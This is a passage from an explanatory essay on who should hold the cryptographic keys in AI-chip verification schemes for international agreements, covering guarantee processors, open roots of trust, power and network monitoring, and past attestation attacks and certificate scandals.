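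The rule on licences protects strongly against a cut-off, because with five issuers, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped. But any one of them could keep its own chips running while it broke the agreement. The licence would then work mainly against smugglers and terrorist groups whom no issuer wanted to help. That may be worth having, but it would do little to enforce a treaty against a major power.

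Finally, Aarne and Petrie argue that states would adopt something like this only if they thought AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose some form of control anyway. Joint control, they argue, would at least be more private and less one-sided. This is convincing if the alternative is a national licence key, such as the one Bill Foster's planned American bill would require, but less so if governments would otherwise settle for inspectors and records, which can't switch off a chip.

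### One processor from each bloc

States that couldn't agree on a single guarantee processor might use two. Each bloc would design and manufacture its own processor to a common specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie recommend this design for a world with only a few mutually suspicious blocs.

A backdoor in one processor would then be little help in forging a report, because the other processor wouldn't produce the same forgery. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they thought the blocs weren't colluding.

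The design could also remove the need for a shared certifying root. Each bloc could certify its own processor, and every report could carry two signatures. China would check the signature that traces back to a Chinese root, and the United States would check the one that traces back to an American root. Both signatures would cover the same statement about the same AI chip, whereas in the combined Intel and NVIDIA check, each company vouches for a different component.

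Some component still has to compare the two outputs, and both sides have to trust it and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In their example, duplication raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the total. Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical part of the series, that developers might tolerate 5% if regulation required it and 20% if there were high-level support. Using two processors would therefore probably require high-level political support.

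Requiring outputs to match does less to prevent denial of service. A bloc could build its processor to give a wrong answer when it receives a hidden signal, which would lock the other bloc's chips. Aarne and Petrie reject a related plan, in which each bloc would build the guarantee processor for the other's chips, because deliberate flaws might let the builder restrict those chips. The same worry applies here to some extent, although a bloc that used the trick would reveal that its processor was compromised.

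Innocent mismatches could also be a nuisance. If each device had one every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 devices would have about 27 a day. The designers would need a way to restart a locked device without letting cheaters do the same.

### Taking firmware approval away from the maker

All of this assumes new hardware. For the secure boot features already built into AI chips, Baker and colleagues briefly suggest that if the parties don't trust the maker, it may be feasible to transfer the authority to approve firmware to a verifier the parties choose, by revoking the maker's key.

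They don't set out the procedure for a transfer, but the maker would probably have to sign a final update that adds the verifier's public key and cancels the maker's own. From then on, the chip would load only firmware signed by the verifier. Rollback protection would stop anyone from reinstalling an older version that still accepts the maker's key.

The maker, or a government that can give it orders, therefore has to cooperate at least once. The chip's permanent boot code also has to allow the change, and manufacturers often fix that code in the silicon, where it can't be updated. Replacing the chips would be very expensive. To illustrate the scale, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

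A transfer would also leave the maker with other sources of power. Baker and colleagues list the secure generation of device keys as a separate problem, and a new firmware key would not stop anyone from using device keys copied at the factory. They have a better answer for reference values. The two sides could run an approved start-up together in a protected environment and record the fingerprints themselves, so neither would have to accept the maker's list.

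The choice of verifier matters a great deal. If the United States were checking China and took over the firmware key for Chinese data centres, it could sign firmware that read Chinese models. China would then have to trust the American government instead of an American company it already distrusted. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and the case for several approvers is at least as strong for firmware. The key would most naturally go to a quorum that included the inspected state, although several governments would probably take longer than a single agency to review an urgent fix.

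### What the treaty proposals ask for

Six of the eight proposals for international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include at least one control that would need a trusted signer. Three include offline licensing through firmware, four include kill switches, and four require an authority's approval before certain training runs. The proposal by Baker and colleagues would be a seventh, because it also discusses licences, although the comparison doesn't list them.

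Each of these controls leaves open who would give the permission or the order to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse institutional design or sovereignty, so their judgement that inspectors could reliably control known facilities is a technical one. A government could accept that judgement and still refuse to give a foreign official access to the controls.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats it as a political choice where to locate a licensing system, what kind of institution should oversee verification, and whether an international institution is desirable at all. According to the report, states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes uses special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, along with a separate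 data centre that both sides have checked. Both sides would then rely less on keys inside every AI chip and more on a building they can inspect.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also begin with physical control. According to its commentary, chips would probably either be monitored continuously on site or stay switched off until remote monitoring technology is mature. Inspectors do not need a certificate chain to confirm that a machine is powered off, so states could sign such a treaty before deciding who would hold the keys. They would have to decide later, when they wanted to replace the inspectors with remote monitoring. The commentary also discusses less invasive checks for sensitive sites, which could make the treaty easier to accept but might look unfair. Separate national keys for military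 chips would have the same advantage and drawback.

These simpler arrangements have an advantage in timing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that guarantee processors built into AI chips would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034. Adding hardware to existing machines could be quicker, though an attacker might find that hardware easier to disconnect.

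*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes guarantee processors as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel, partly to reduce risks sooner. If governments took that advice, the first key they had to share might be a licence key for fairly ordinary GPUs. That key would give them joint power to stop the chips, but NVIDIA would still sign the firmware.

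## The case for owner-held keys and outside instruments

Every arrangement so far gives somebody other than a chip's owner a key that the owner depends on. Some people reject all of these arrangements. They think a computer's owner should control the keys inside it, and anyone who wants to check what the computer is doing should find a way that doesn't need those keys.

This view comes from a dispute in 2002 and 2003 over trusted computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD to put a security chip in personal computers. The chip, an early TPM, would store keys and sign reports about the computer's software, much as a GPU's security processor does now.

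### The dispute over trusted computing

In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled the infrastructure behind these chips would gain "a huge amount of power". At an industry meeting in Berlin, he imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one to launch missiles at China and one to turn off China's PCs, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. An audience member asked about the button for Europe. Anderson conceded that the scenario might be slightly exaggerated.

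He also pointed out that the US Defense Department defines a trusted component as one that can break the security policy. By that definition, a trusted key holder can do harm, even if it is trustworthy.

In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, objected to computers containing keys that their owners couldn't see, because programs could use those keys to impose other people's rules on the owner. Supporters replied that owners could always switch the chip off, but owners who did so would lose access to the files and services that depended on it. Anderson expected this loss to become intolerable by about 2008.

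That forecast was too early. In a postscript, Stallman conceded that as of 2015 the TPM had failed to enforce copying restrictions and was not dangerous. He withdrew that reassurance in 2022, when newer TPMs supported remote attestation and some banking apps were refusing to run on a modified version of Android.

In Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an anonymous blogger critical of the campaign foresaw the delay in attestation, arguing that nobody had a worldwide system of certificates and revocation to support it. NVIDIA already has such a system for its data-centre GPUs, so Anderson's warning fits AI chips better than it fitted the PCs he was writing about.

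### Letting owners change the report

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, tried to keep the security chip while removing its power over owners. EFF technologist Seth Schoen was sketching a solution called Owner Override in October 2002, according to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Schoen made the full case for it a year later in *Trusted Computing* (2003).

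A TPM stores its measurements in registers and signs their contents when someone requests a report. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen proposed letting a physically present owner make the chip sign a report with values other than those in the registers. A virus couldn't do this because the override would require physical presence. A remote party would therefore still learn of changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not of changes the owner chose to hide.

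The override addressed the cases that worried Schoen. A bank that accepted only Microsoft's browser could use attestation to turn away customers using any other, even one that imitated Microsoft's. The override would let customers get in by imitation again. Freedom to Tinker's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003) welcomed the idea as a way to restore most of the lost control while keeping most of the security. The companies in the standards group resisted it.

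The obvious reply is that a report proves nothing to someone who distrusts its subject if the subject can alter it. The blogger at Unlimited Freedom compared the override to improving certificates by letting anyone forge them. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, argued more precisely that the override defeats every service that has to guard against malicious users. Arms inspection is the extreme case, because a laboratory that could choose the fingerprints in its chips' reports would choose the ones on the approved list.

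Schoen accepted much of this. He wrote that the override would make it impossible to send data to an adversary's computer and still control what the adversary did with it, and he thought the override was worth that loss. He may have been right for a home PC in 2003, but confidential cloud computing now depends on that kind of control. A cloud company owns the GPUs it rents out, so the override would let it deceive its customers about the machine holding their secrets.

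The override would also do little about the more dangerous keys, because it changes only what a chip reports. A firmware-signing key changes what the chip does, and a licence key can stop the chip from working.

Bechtold suggested that reports should stay truthful and the law should restrict what people do with them. A company could refuse to deal with a computer for security reasons, but not to shut out a competitor. He noted that the settlement of the American antitrust case against Microsoft already had a similar exception for security. He also acknowledged that a company can easily present a commercial motive as a security concern, and he didn't decide between the two approaches. A treaty could limit the use of attestation in the same way, although a government accused of misusing a report would probably cite national security.

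Inspection is compatible with an owner's right to stay silent or to choose the software, but not with a right to lie. An inspector can see when a chip fails to answer and draw conclusions from that. Open hardware roots of trust try to give owners this more limited control.

### How OpenTitan changes owners

OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip that checks a computer's software as it starts. Google launched the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, manages it. The design separates the silicon creator, which makes the chip and assigns its first identity, from the silicon owner, which decides what software the chip runs.

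The chip starts from permanent code in the silicon. That code loads a second stage only if the creator has signed it, and the second stage loads the owner's software only if the owner has signed it. Ownership can pass from one organisation to another:

1. The current owner signs a command that unlocks the chip. It can name the next owner or leave the choice open.
2. The new owner gives the chip a signed block of settings that contains its own public keys.
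3. The new owner signs a command to activate those settings, and the chip stops accepting the old owner's software.
4. The chip generates a new secret for the owner's part of the key hierarchy, so neither owner can use the chip to recover the other's protected data.

The creator doesn't have to approve the sale. The new owner can run any software but can't choose the fingerprint in the report, because the creator's code measures the software before starting it. This is the main difference from Schoen's override.

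However, an owner that loses its unlocking key can no longer reassign the chip. Anyone else who can reassign it has a power over the owner that the design was meant to remove.

### How Caliptra divides the keys

OpenTitan's first product is a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that designers build into a larger processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 and published the design, so makers of data-centre chips can all use the same root of trust. The H100 is too old to contain Caliptra.

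Caliptra's own firmware needs the maker's signature, and the design supports a second signature from the owner. When a chip requires both, neither the maker nor the owner can install new Caliptra firmware without the other's consent. The chip's measurements also cover the owner's key, so a verifier can tell if the key has changed.

Owners also get some protection against keys copied at the factory. After delivery, an owner can add random data to the chip, which then derives a new identity key that nobody could work out from the factory secret alone. This helps an owner who records the new public key straight away more than it helps a stranger. The original factory key certifies the new one, so somebody with a copy of the factory secret could certify an impostor in the same way.

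| Power | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the chip as genuine | The maker, though the owner can add a certificate | The maker, though the owner can add a certificate |
| Approve the first replaceable code | The maker | The maker, together with the owner if the chip requires it |
| Approve the software that runs next | The owner | Depends on the design of the larger chip |
| Add a secret that the factory never had | Yes, when ownership changes | Yes, after delivery |

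The top row matters most to an inspector. An owner's certificate comes from the party under inspection, so the inspector still needs the maker's certificate or some other evidence that the chip is genuine. Open roots take several powers away from the maker, but they don't remove the need for an outside root.

Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the rest. To rule this out, inspectors would have to take apart randomly chosen chips, photograph them layer by layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. They could limit this work to the security block and its connections to the parts it is supposed to control.

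### Checking a data centre from outside

A state that accepted none of these roots could still let inspectors measure its AI chips from outside. Baker and colleagues describe three instruments for this: network taps, power sensors and a trusted cluster that repeats some of the chips' work.

A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors then check whether the sample is consistent with the declared work. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, so a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. Links between individual chips are about ten times faster and often use proprietary technology. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

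An alternative is to read the GPU's memory with a device plugged into a spare slot in the server. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA supports direct memory access by other companies' devices. But a sophisticated owner might falsify the data on its way to the device, and NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks this kind of access.

Inspectors can test a declaration more directly by re-running some of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The developer gives the inspectors its code, data and checkpoints inside a secure facility. The inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and check whether they get roughly the same result.

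If a developer has falsified 5% of the segments and the inspectors re-run 60, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The method is much weaker against a developer who joins two genuine training runs. If only one segment in 1,000 contains the join, 60 random checks have a 6% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's numbers.

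A developer could also write code that fakes training by copying in finished numbers hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest checks against this, including a random starting point and a random order for the data, but admit unknown attacks may remain. The random order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes.

Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared work took place. Power sensors help to establish whether the chips did anything else.

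### Accounting for every chip-hour

In the simplest method that Baker and colleagues describe, power sensors show how long the chips were active, and inspectors work out how much of that time the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It can vary from below 1% to about 90%, so the result depends largely on the utilisation estimate.

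Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 million | 0.3 million (4%) |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.6 million (23%) |

If the developer says it achieved 40% but really achieved 50%, it could hide a second run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third as large as the declared one. If the inspectors assume 50% to be safe and an honest developer achieved only 40%, they will accuse it of leaving almost a quarter of its computing time unexplained.

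Inspectors could narrow the range by comparing the pattern of power use with what they would expect from the declared program. This is also difficult, because a chip's efficiency depends on the type of calculation, its clock speed, its cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend these methods mainly for cases where a small undeclared share would be acceptable. A 5% margin on a national fleet of a million chips would cover 50,000 chips, enough for a large training run. The same margin becomes more dangerous as chips and algorithms improve.

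Installation is also a problem, because the smallest margins might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip. NVIDIA alone shipped an estimated half a million H100s in 2023 and expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper, and a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would need only about 1,400 sensors. But a few chips doing something different might not show up in a rack's total power.

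### The instruments have keys and factories too

Outside instruments don't remove the question of who holds the keys. A sensor that reports remotely has to sign its readings, or the data centre's owner could replace them with old readings from a month when nothing prohibited was running. Somebody has to put that signing key into the sensor and certify it. Inspectors could avoid remote signatures by collecting readings in person, but they would still have to trust the sensor and its seals.

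A power sensor's key gives its holder much less control, though. The holder could forge evidence about electricity use, but couldn't read a model, replace a GPU's firmware or stop a chip. Power sensors are also simple enough for each side to fit its own to the same cable and compare the results, without sharing a root of trust.

Network taps are more sensitive because they capture the data itself. If the traffic is encrypted, the tap is useless unless the owner discloses the decryption keys. Baker and colleagues suggest using those keys only on chips that the owner supervises, or leaving confidential computing off during normal operation. The first option creates another key to guard. The second removes a protection that many customers want, and it conflicts with the newest racks, which encrypt the links between GPUs.

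Each side would also worry about what the other had built into the devices. The precautions that Baker and colleagues propose are:

- All parties use the same simple, open design, which they might develop together.
- The inspected state watches the devices being made, scans them and takes a random sample apart.
- The devices have no internet connection, so they can't send secrets out and an inspector can't send a sabotage command to thousands of them at once.
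- The inspectors use suppliers they trust and regularly check the enclosures for tampering.

These precautions are easier to apply to a sensor than to a GPU. A sensor doesn't have to be fast, so its designers can put security first, and the parties can replace a faulty batch without replacing the AI chips. Petrie and colleagues want all parties to monitor the supply chain for their guarantee processor too, but that device can read everything a chip sends or receives.

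The trusted cluster is the hardest instrument to separate from the chip makers. The inspectors would supply and operate its computers, while the inspected state would control what left the building. But training is easiest to repeat on the type of chip originally used, and if the inspected state's own industry made that chip, a hidden function in it could make a false declaration look correct. Inspectors could have the developer convert its code to run on chips the inspectors trust. They could also simulate the suspect chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, so it would work only for tiny samples.

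None of these instruments can measure a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To find one, the inspectors would need to track chips from the factory, or rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Licences the inspector can watch but not refuse

Operating licences could help with hidden data centres without giving the inspector Anderson's red button. In Baker and colleagues' intermediate arrangement, mentioned earlier, the inspected state renews its own licences while the inspector watches. The state's AI chips would accept licences only from a short, agreed list of approving chips. The inspector could record renewal requests through a network tap, or control physical access so that no request reached an approving chip unseen. It could then compare the number of renewals with the number of declared chips.

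If a state declares 100,000 chips with 90-day licences and evenly spread renewals, the inspector should see about 1,111 renewals a day. If the inspector sees 1,300, about 117,000 chips are in use, and the state has to explain the undeclared 17,000.

The inspector learns this but cannot stop any chips. It would have to respond by other means, and a state that left the agreement could keep renewing its own licences. That makes the arrangement weak as enforcement, but much easier for a major power to accept. The inspector could force a shutdown only by sabotaging the approving chips and their backups.

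The scheme works only if the list of approving chips is complete. A state that secretly added another approving chip could license a hidden data centre. The firmware in every AI chip would contain the list, so whoever held the firmware-signing key could change it. If the inspected state held that key alone, the inspector couldn't rely on the count, and if the inspector held it alone, it could remove every approving chip from the list and regain its veto. Requiring both to sign new firmware, as Caliptra can require of its maker and owner, would prevent either from changing the list alone, but either could then block a security fix.

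## Would false certificates or hidden access be detected?

A powerful key holder is easier to accept if others would detect any abuse. People who favor giving the keys to chip makers count on the commercial damage of a scandal to deter abuse, but that depends on somebody discovering the false certificate. National authorities answer to legislatures and courts, which can punish only the abuse they learn about. States that jointly sign firmware assume that each member's engineers would spot spying code before signing it. People who want to leave the keys with owners rely least on the chips' signatures, but they still assume that inspectors would notice a doctored sensor.

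A false report signed with the right key passes every check, so the signature can't reveal the abuse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together add a fake machine to a network of protected ones, perhaps without anyone noticing. Evidence of abuse has to come from elsewhere, such as a duplicate identity, a public record or an employee who discloses it.

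### Keys taken from server processors

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the protected memory of server processors, all of which require physical access to the machine. The attacks are WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), Battering RAM (described by KU Leuven, a Belgian university whose researchers took part) and TEE.fail (summarised in Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

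| Attack | Reported equipment cost | Servers affected | What the researchers could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel, with older DDR4 memory | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Protected memory, which on Intel can include attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and private keys used by customers' programs on AMD |

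An attestation key here either serves as a device key or certifies the key that does. TEE.fail matters most because it works on recent servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines that still counted as fully trusted. Their equipment cost less than 1% of an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

Anyone with one of these keys can sign a report describing any software running on any computer. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), the computer could even contain another company's processor.

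The attack also defeated GPU attestation, although the researchers didn't extract a key from a GPU. Goodin explains that NVIDIA's reports didn't tie a GPU to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could use a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. In their demonstration, AI software passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The weakness affected both H100-generation and Blackwell GPUs.

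This is serious for a customer deciding where to send a confidential model. It does less harm to an inspector who only wants to count GPUs, because a borrowed report still identifies a real GPU. An inspector with a complete list might notice the same GPU appearing in reports from two sites.

According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), AMD's attestation signing happens in a separate chip and withstands the TEE.fail attack. But Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to recover the root attestation secret of an older AMD server processor. A forger with that secret could sign valid reports for any firmware version.

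The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven says someone with access to the motherboard could carry out the separate attack it developed without leaving a trace.

### What the makers replied

Intel and AMD both answered that their products were never meant to resist such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. Most of that reduction would have to come from the physical controls, because TDX is one of the technologies the researchers had just broken.

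A quick fix is unlikely because the weakness comes from how server processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no microcode update can change this on existing chips. Intel's early desktop version used stronger encryption but protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers may need to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger encryption would slow them down considerably. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server, but it offers an integrity feature on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

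Intel, in its earlier notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. This is reasonable advice for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings and would gain little by attacking its own machines. An arms inspector, however, would have to apply it to a building that an adversary controls.

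### When the inspected party owns the building

A laboratory or state under inspection employs the technicians and can open a server whenever inspectors are absent. Goodin reports that the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and that the attacker doesn't need to reconnect the equipment afterwards. An inspector who arrived a week later could find an ordinary server with a valid certificate chain.

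A verifier can sometimes detect a stolen attestation key. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the maker's certificate ties the key to the identity of the chip it came from. If someone used one stolen key for 500 servers, a verifier that kept records would see the same chip identity for all of them. But an owner of 500 genuine processors could extract a key from each, and no identity would repeat.

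Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes that verifiers also check who manages a machine. The managing organisation would sign a certificate for each processor's permanent identity, and the verifier would compare that identity with the one in the chip maker's evidence. In tests on Intel processors, this added about 5 milliseconds to verification. The organisation could withdraw its certificate as soon as it suspected a machine, without waiting for the chip maker to act.

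This would help a bank that wants its data to stay in a known provider's data centre. It would do little for a treaty, because Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and an inspected state always has physical access to its own machines.

Moving the machine to a neutral building would be a better answer. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing private AI workloads inside protected hardware, recommends a host with no reason to attack either side. The developer then couldn't forge the result, and the host would have no motive to steal the developer's files. The proposal suggests cloud providers, since they already keep outsiders away from their servers. Goodin warns that a government might be able to order a cloud provider to attack its own machines.

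It is practical for a neutral party to house the few servers that check evidence, but few governments would move 100,000 GPUs into another party's building. The main cluster would therefore need seals, cameras or tamper-resistant enclosures.

The owner may also have taken the keys before the agreement began, and even perfect guarding after that would be too late. Sakurai mentions a reset function on Intel machines, which an organisation can use at deployment to replace information that somebody might later use for forgery. A treaty could require a similar reset in front of inspectors, followed by continuous physical control. These steps wouldn't help with AMD's older processor if somebody had already taken the permanent secret from which its keys are derived.

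### DigiNotar and the public logs

The best-known case of false certification involved DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates that web browsers accepted as proof of a website's identity. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone then used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

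DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July, revoked some certificates and told the public nothing. The false Google certificate was discovered in late August because an Iranian user saw a warning in Chrome. Google had built a list of acceptable keys for its own sites into the browser, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers would have accepted. Browser makers soon removed DigiNotar's roots, and the company went bankrupt in September.

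The DigiNotar case supports the claim that exposure can destroy a dishonest or careless key holder. But the threat of losing business didn't make DigiNotar confess, and probably gave it a reason to stay quiet. The discovery depended on an independent list. A regulator that kept its own list of GPU public keys would have the same advantage over one that accepted anything signed under NVIDIA's root.

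Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency. Certificate issuers submit their certificates to public logs, and the major browsers now reject new public certificates that don't come with evidence of logging. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in their name. In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for its own domain that the security company Symantec had issued without permission, in what Symantec said was a test.

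The log's operator can't secretly delete an entry. The log software computes a fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry changes that final fingerprint. The operator can prove that a certificate is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 intermediate fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the final fingerprints they receive.

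A chip maker could log its device certificates in this way, but fewer people would be able to recognise a false entry. Google can recognise a false certificate for google.com because it knows which ones it ordered, but if NVIDIA certified a GPU that didn't exist, there would be no owner to notice. Somebody would have to compare the log with an independent count from the factories. If inspectors had counted 1,000,000 finished GPUs and the log contained 1,000,050 certificates, NVIDIA would have to explain the extra 50. NVIDIA might object to publishing its production figures, but it could show the full log only to inspectors.

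A certificate log also can't reveal that a private key has been stolen, because the thief uses the genuine chip's certificate, which is legitimately in the log. Logs can therefore help catch a holder who issues false certificates, but preventing the kind of theft in TEE.fail depends on physical security.

### Apple and the order to sign altered software

A government can also try to compel an honest company. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write software that removed the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. The FBI couldn't use its own software because the phone accepted only software signed by Apple.

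Apple fought the order in public. In March the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections. The dispute therefore did not settle whether an American court can force a company to use its firmware-signing key against a customer.

The order allowed Apple to make software that would run only on that phone, so other customers would have had no altered copy to examine. The public learned about the plan because the order was public and Apple chose to resist. A secret order to a company that complied might have led to no court dispute and left no suspicious file on anyone else's phone.

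A public firmware log would make this harder to hide. If chips or verifiers rejected any version missing from the log, the company would have to publish the altered software's fingerprint before anyone could use it. Observers would see that an extra version existed, though they might not learn what it did or who was meant to receive it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple now runs a system of this kind for AI. Private Cloud Compute, which the company announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's published design works roughly as follows:

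1. Apple adds the fingerprint of every production version of the server software to a log that doesn't allow deletions.
2. Each server attests to the version it is running.
3. The user's device encrypts a request so that only servers running a logged version can read it.
4. Apple publishes the software itself, so that outside researchers can check it against the fingerprint and look for hidden access.

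A signed list of reference values gives less assurance than this, because a signature doesn't show whether every customer received the same list. Apple also sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. That makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. An AI data centre under a treaty wouldn't have this protection, because everyone would know whose machines they were.

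Apple allowed itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging its fingerprint, so researchers might examine a harmful version only after it had been in use for weeks. They could also miss a back door that looked like an ordinary programming mistake. Apple also writes the software on the user's device that checks the log, so a government that distrusted Apple would want its own verifier.

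The log covers software, and Apple checks hardware separately. It photographs the servers' components in high resolution before sealing each machine, then checks the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple certifies the server's keys only after this second check. This is more than most makers promise, but the public can't repeat the check, and Apple still signs the certificate.

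### Has a chip maker read its customers' work?

The attack papers, company notices and press reports on these technologies document no case of an AI chip maker using its signing keys to read customers' work. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because these sources focus on what outsiders could steal, and nobody has published a systematic search for abuse by the makers. China's regulator has said it suspects that NVIDIA's GPUs contain back doors but has published no proof, and NVIDIA denies it.

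Outsiders would also find it hard to investigate, given how little documentation Gu and colleagues had. NVIDIA's terms openly let it collect some data, but nothing close to a customer's model.

A maker can keep such access hidden for decades, as Crypto AG did. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned this Swiss company, which sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. They arranged for weaknesses in many of the machines and read the customers' messages. Some customers became suspicious, but the full story of the ownership became public only in 2020. Those customers shared far less expertise than today's security researchers, who examine the same products and publish their findings. Even so, the case makes it hard to treat the absence of a scandal as proof of good conduct.

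### Altered chips and the chance of sampling one

Hidden access could also be in the silicon, where a firmware log wouldn't show it. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. Testers would check the chips' behaviour, see whether the self-disabling mechanism responded to tampering, and photograph the silicon to compare it with the design.

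If each chip has a probability *p* of selection and a factory has altered *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

(Aarne and Petrie describe this formula as the chance that no altered chip is sampled, but they use it correctly.) Testers might also fail to recognise an altered chip. If they recognise a fraction *d* of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

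| Altered chips | Chance of catching one if testers recognise all of them | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

Whether these chances of detection are high enough depends on the attacker's aim. Aarne and Petrie say that secretly training a large model would require many compromised devices, while stealing a powerful model might require only one. Sampling at this rate therefore protects well against large-scale cheating but hardly at all against a single act of espionage.

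Testers would have to sample about 3% of production to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips. For 100,000 GPUs, that is about 3,000 chips, which would cost around $90 million at $30,000 each if testing destroyed them. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by photographing only some of the sampled chips in detail.

They also suggest assigning finished devices to customers at random. A spy who had altered 100 chips out of a million couldn't choose which data centre received them. A cluster of 10,000 chips would receive one altered chip on average, and the chance of receiving none would be about 37%. Random assignment makes an attack on a particular customer less reliable, but a patient attacker might accept those odds.

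Factory sampling can't detect changes that an owner makes after delivery, so inspectors would need to repeat the sampling at the data centre. Comparing chips with the approved design also doesn't reveal a weakness in the design itself, because every chip would match.

### Tests that could settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about detection rates that nobody has measured. Governments and chip makers could measure them with controlled trials before relying on any key holder:

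- **False certificates:** A maker could issue a few under an auditor's supervision and enter them in a trial log. If monitors found them within days, it would be safer to leave the certifying root with the maker. If nobody noticed, regulators would need their own lists of device keys.
- **Spying firmware:** An independent group could add hidden changes to firmware and give it to the reviewers who would advise each government. Suppose the reviewers found all 60 changes in a trial. If they really missed 5% of such changes, they would have only a 4.6% chance of a perfect score. A poor result would weaken the case for joint signing, because several governments could all approve the same back door.
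- **Altered hardware:** Testers could receive ordinary chips mixed with deliberately altered ones. Their success rate would supply the missing value of *d* in the sampling formula.
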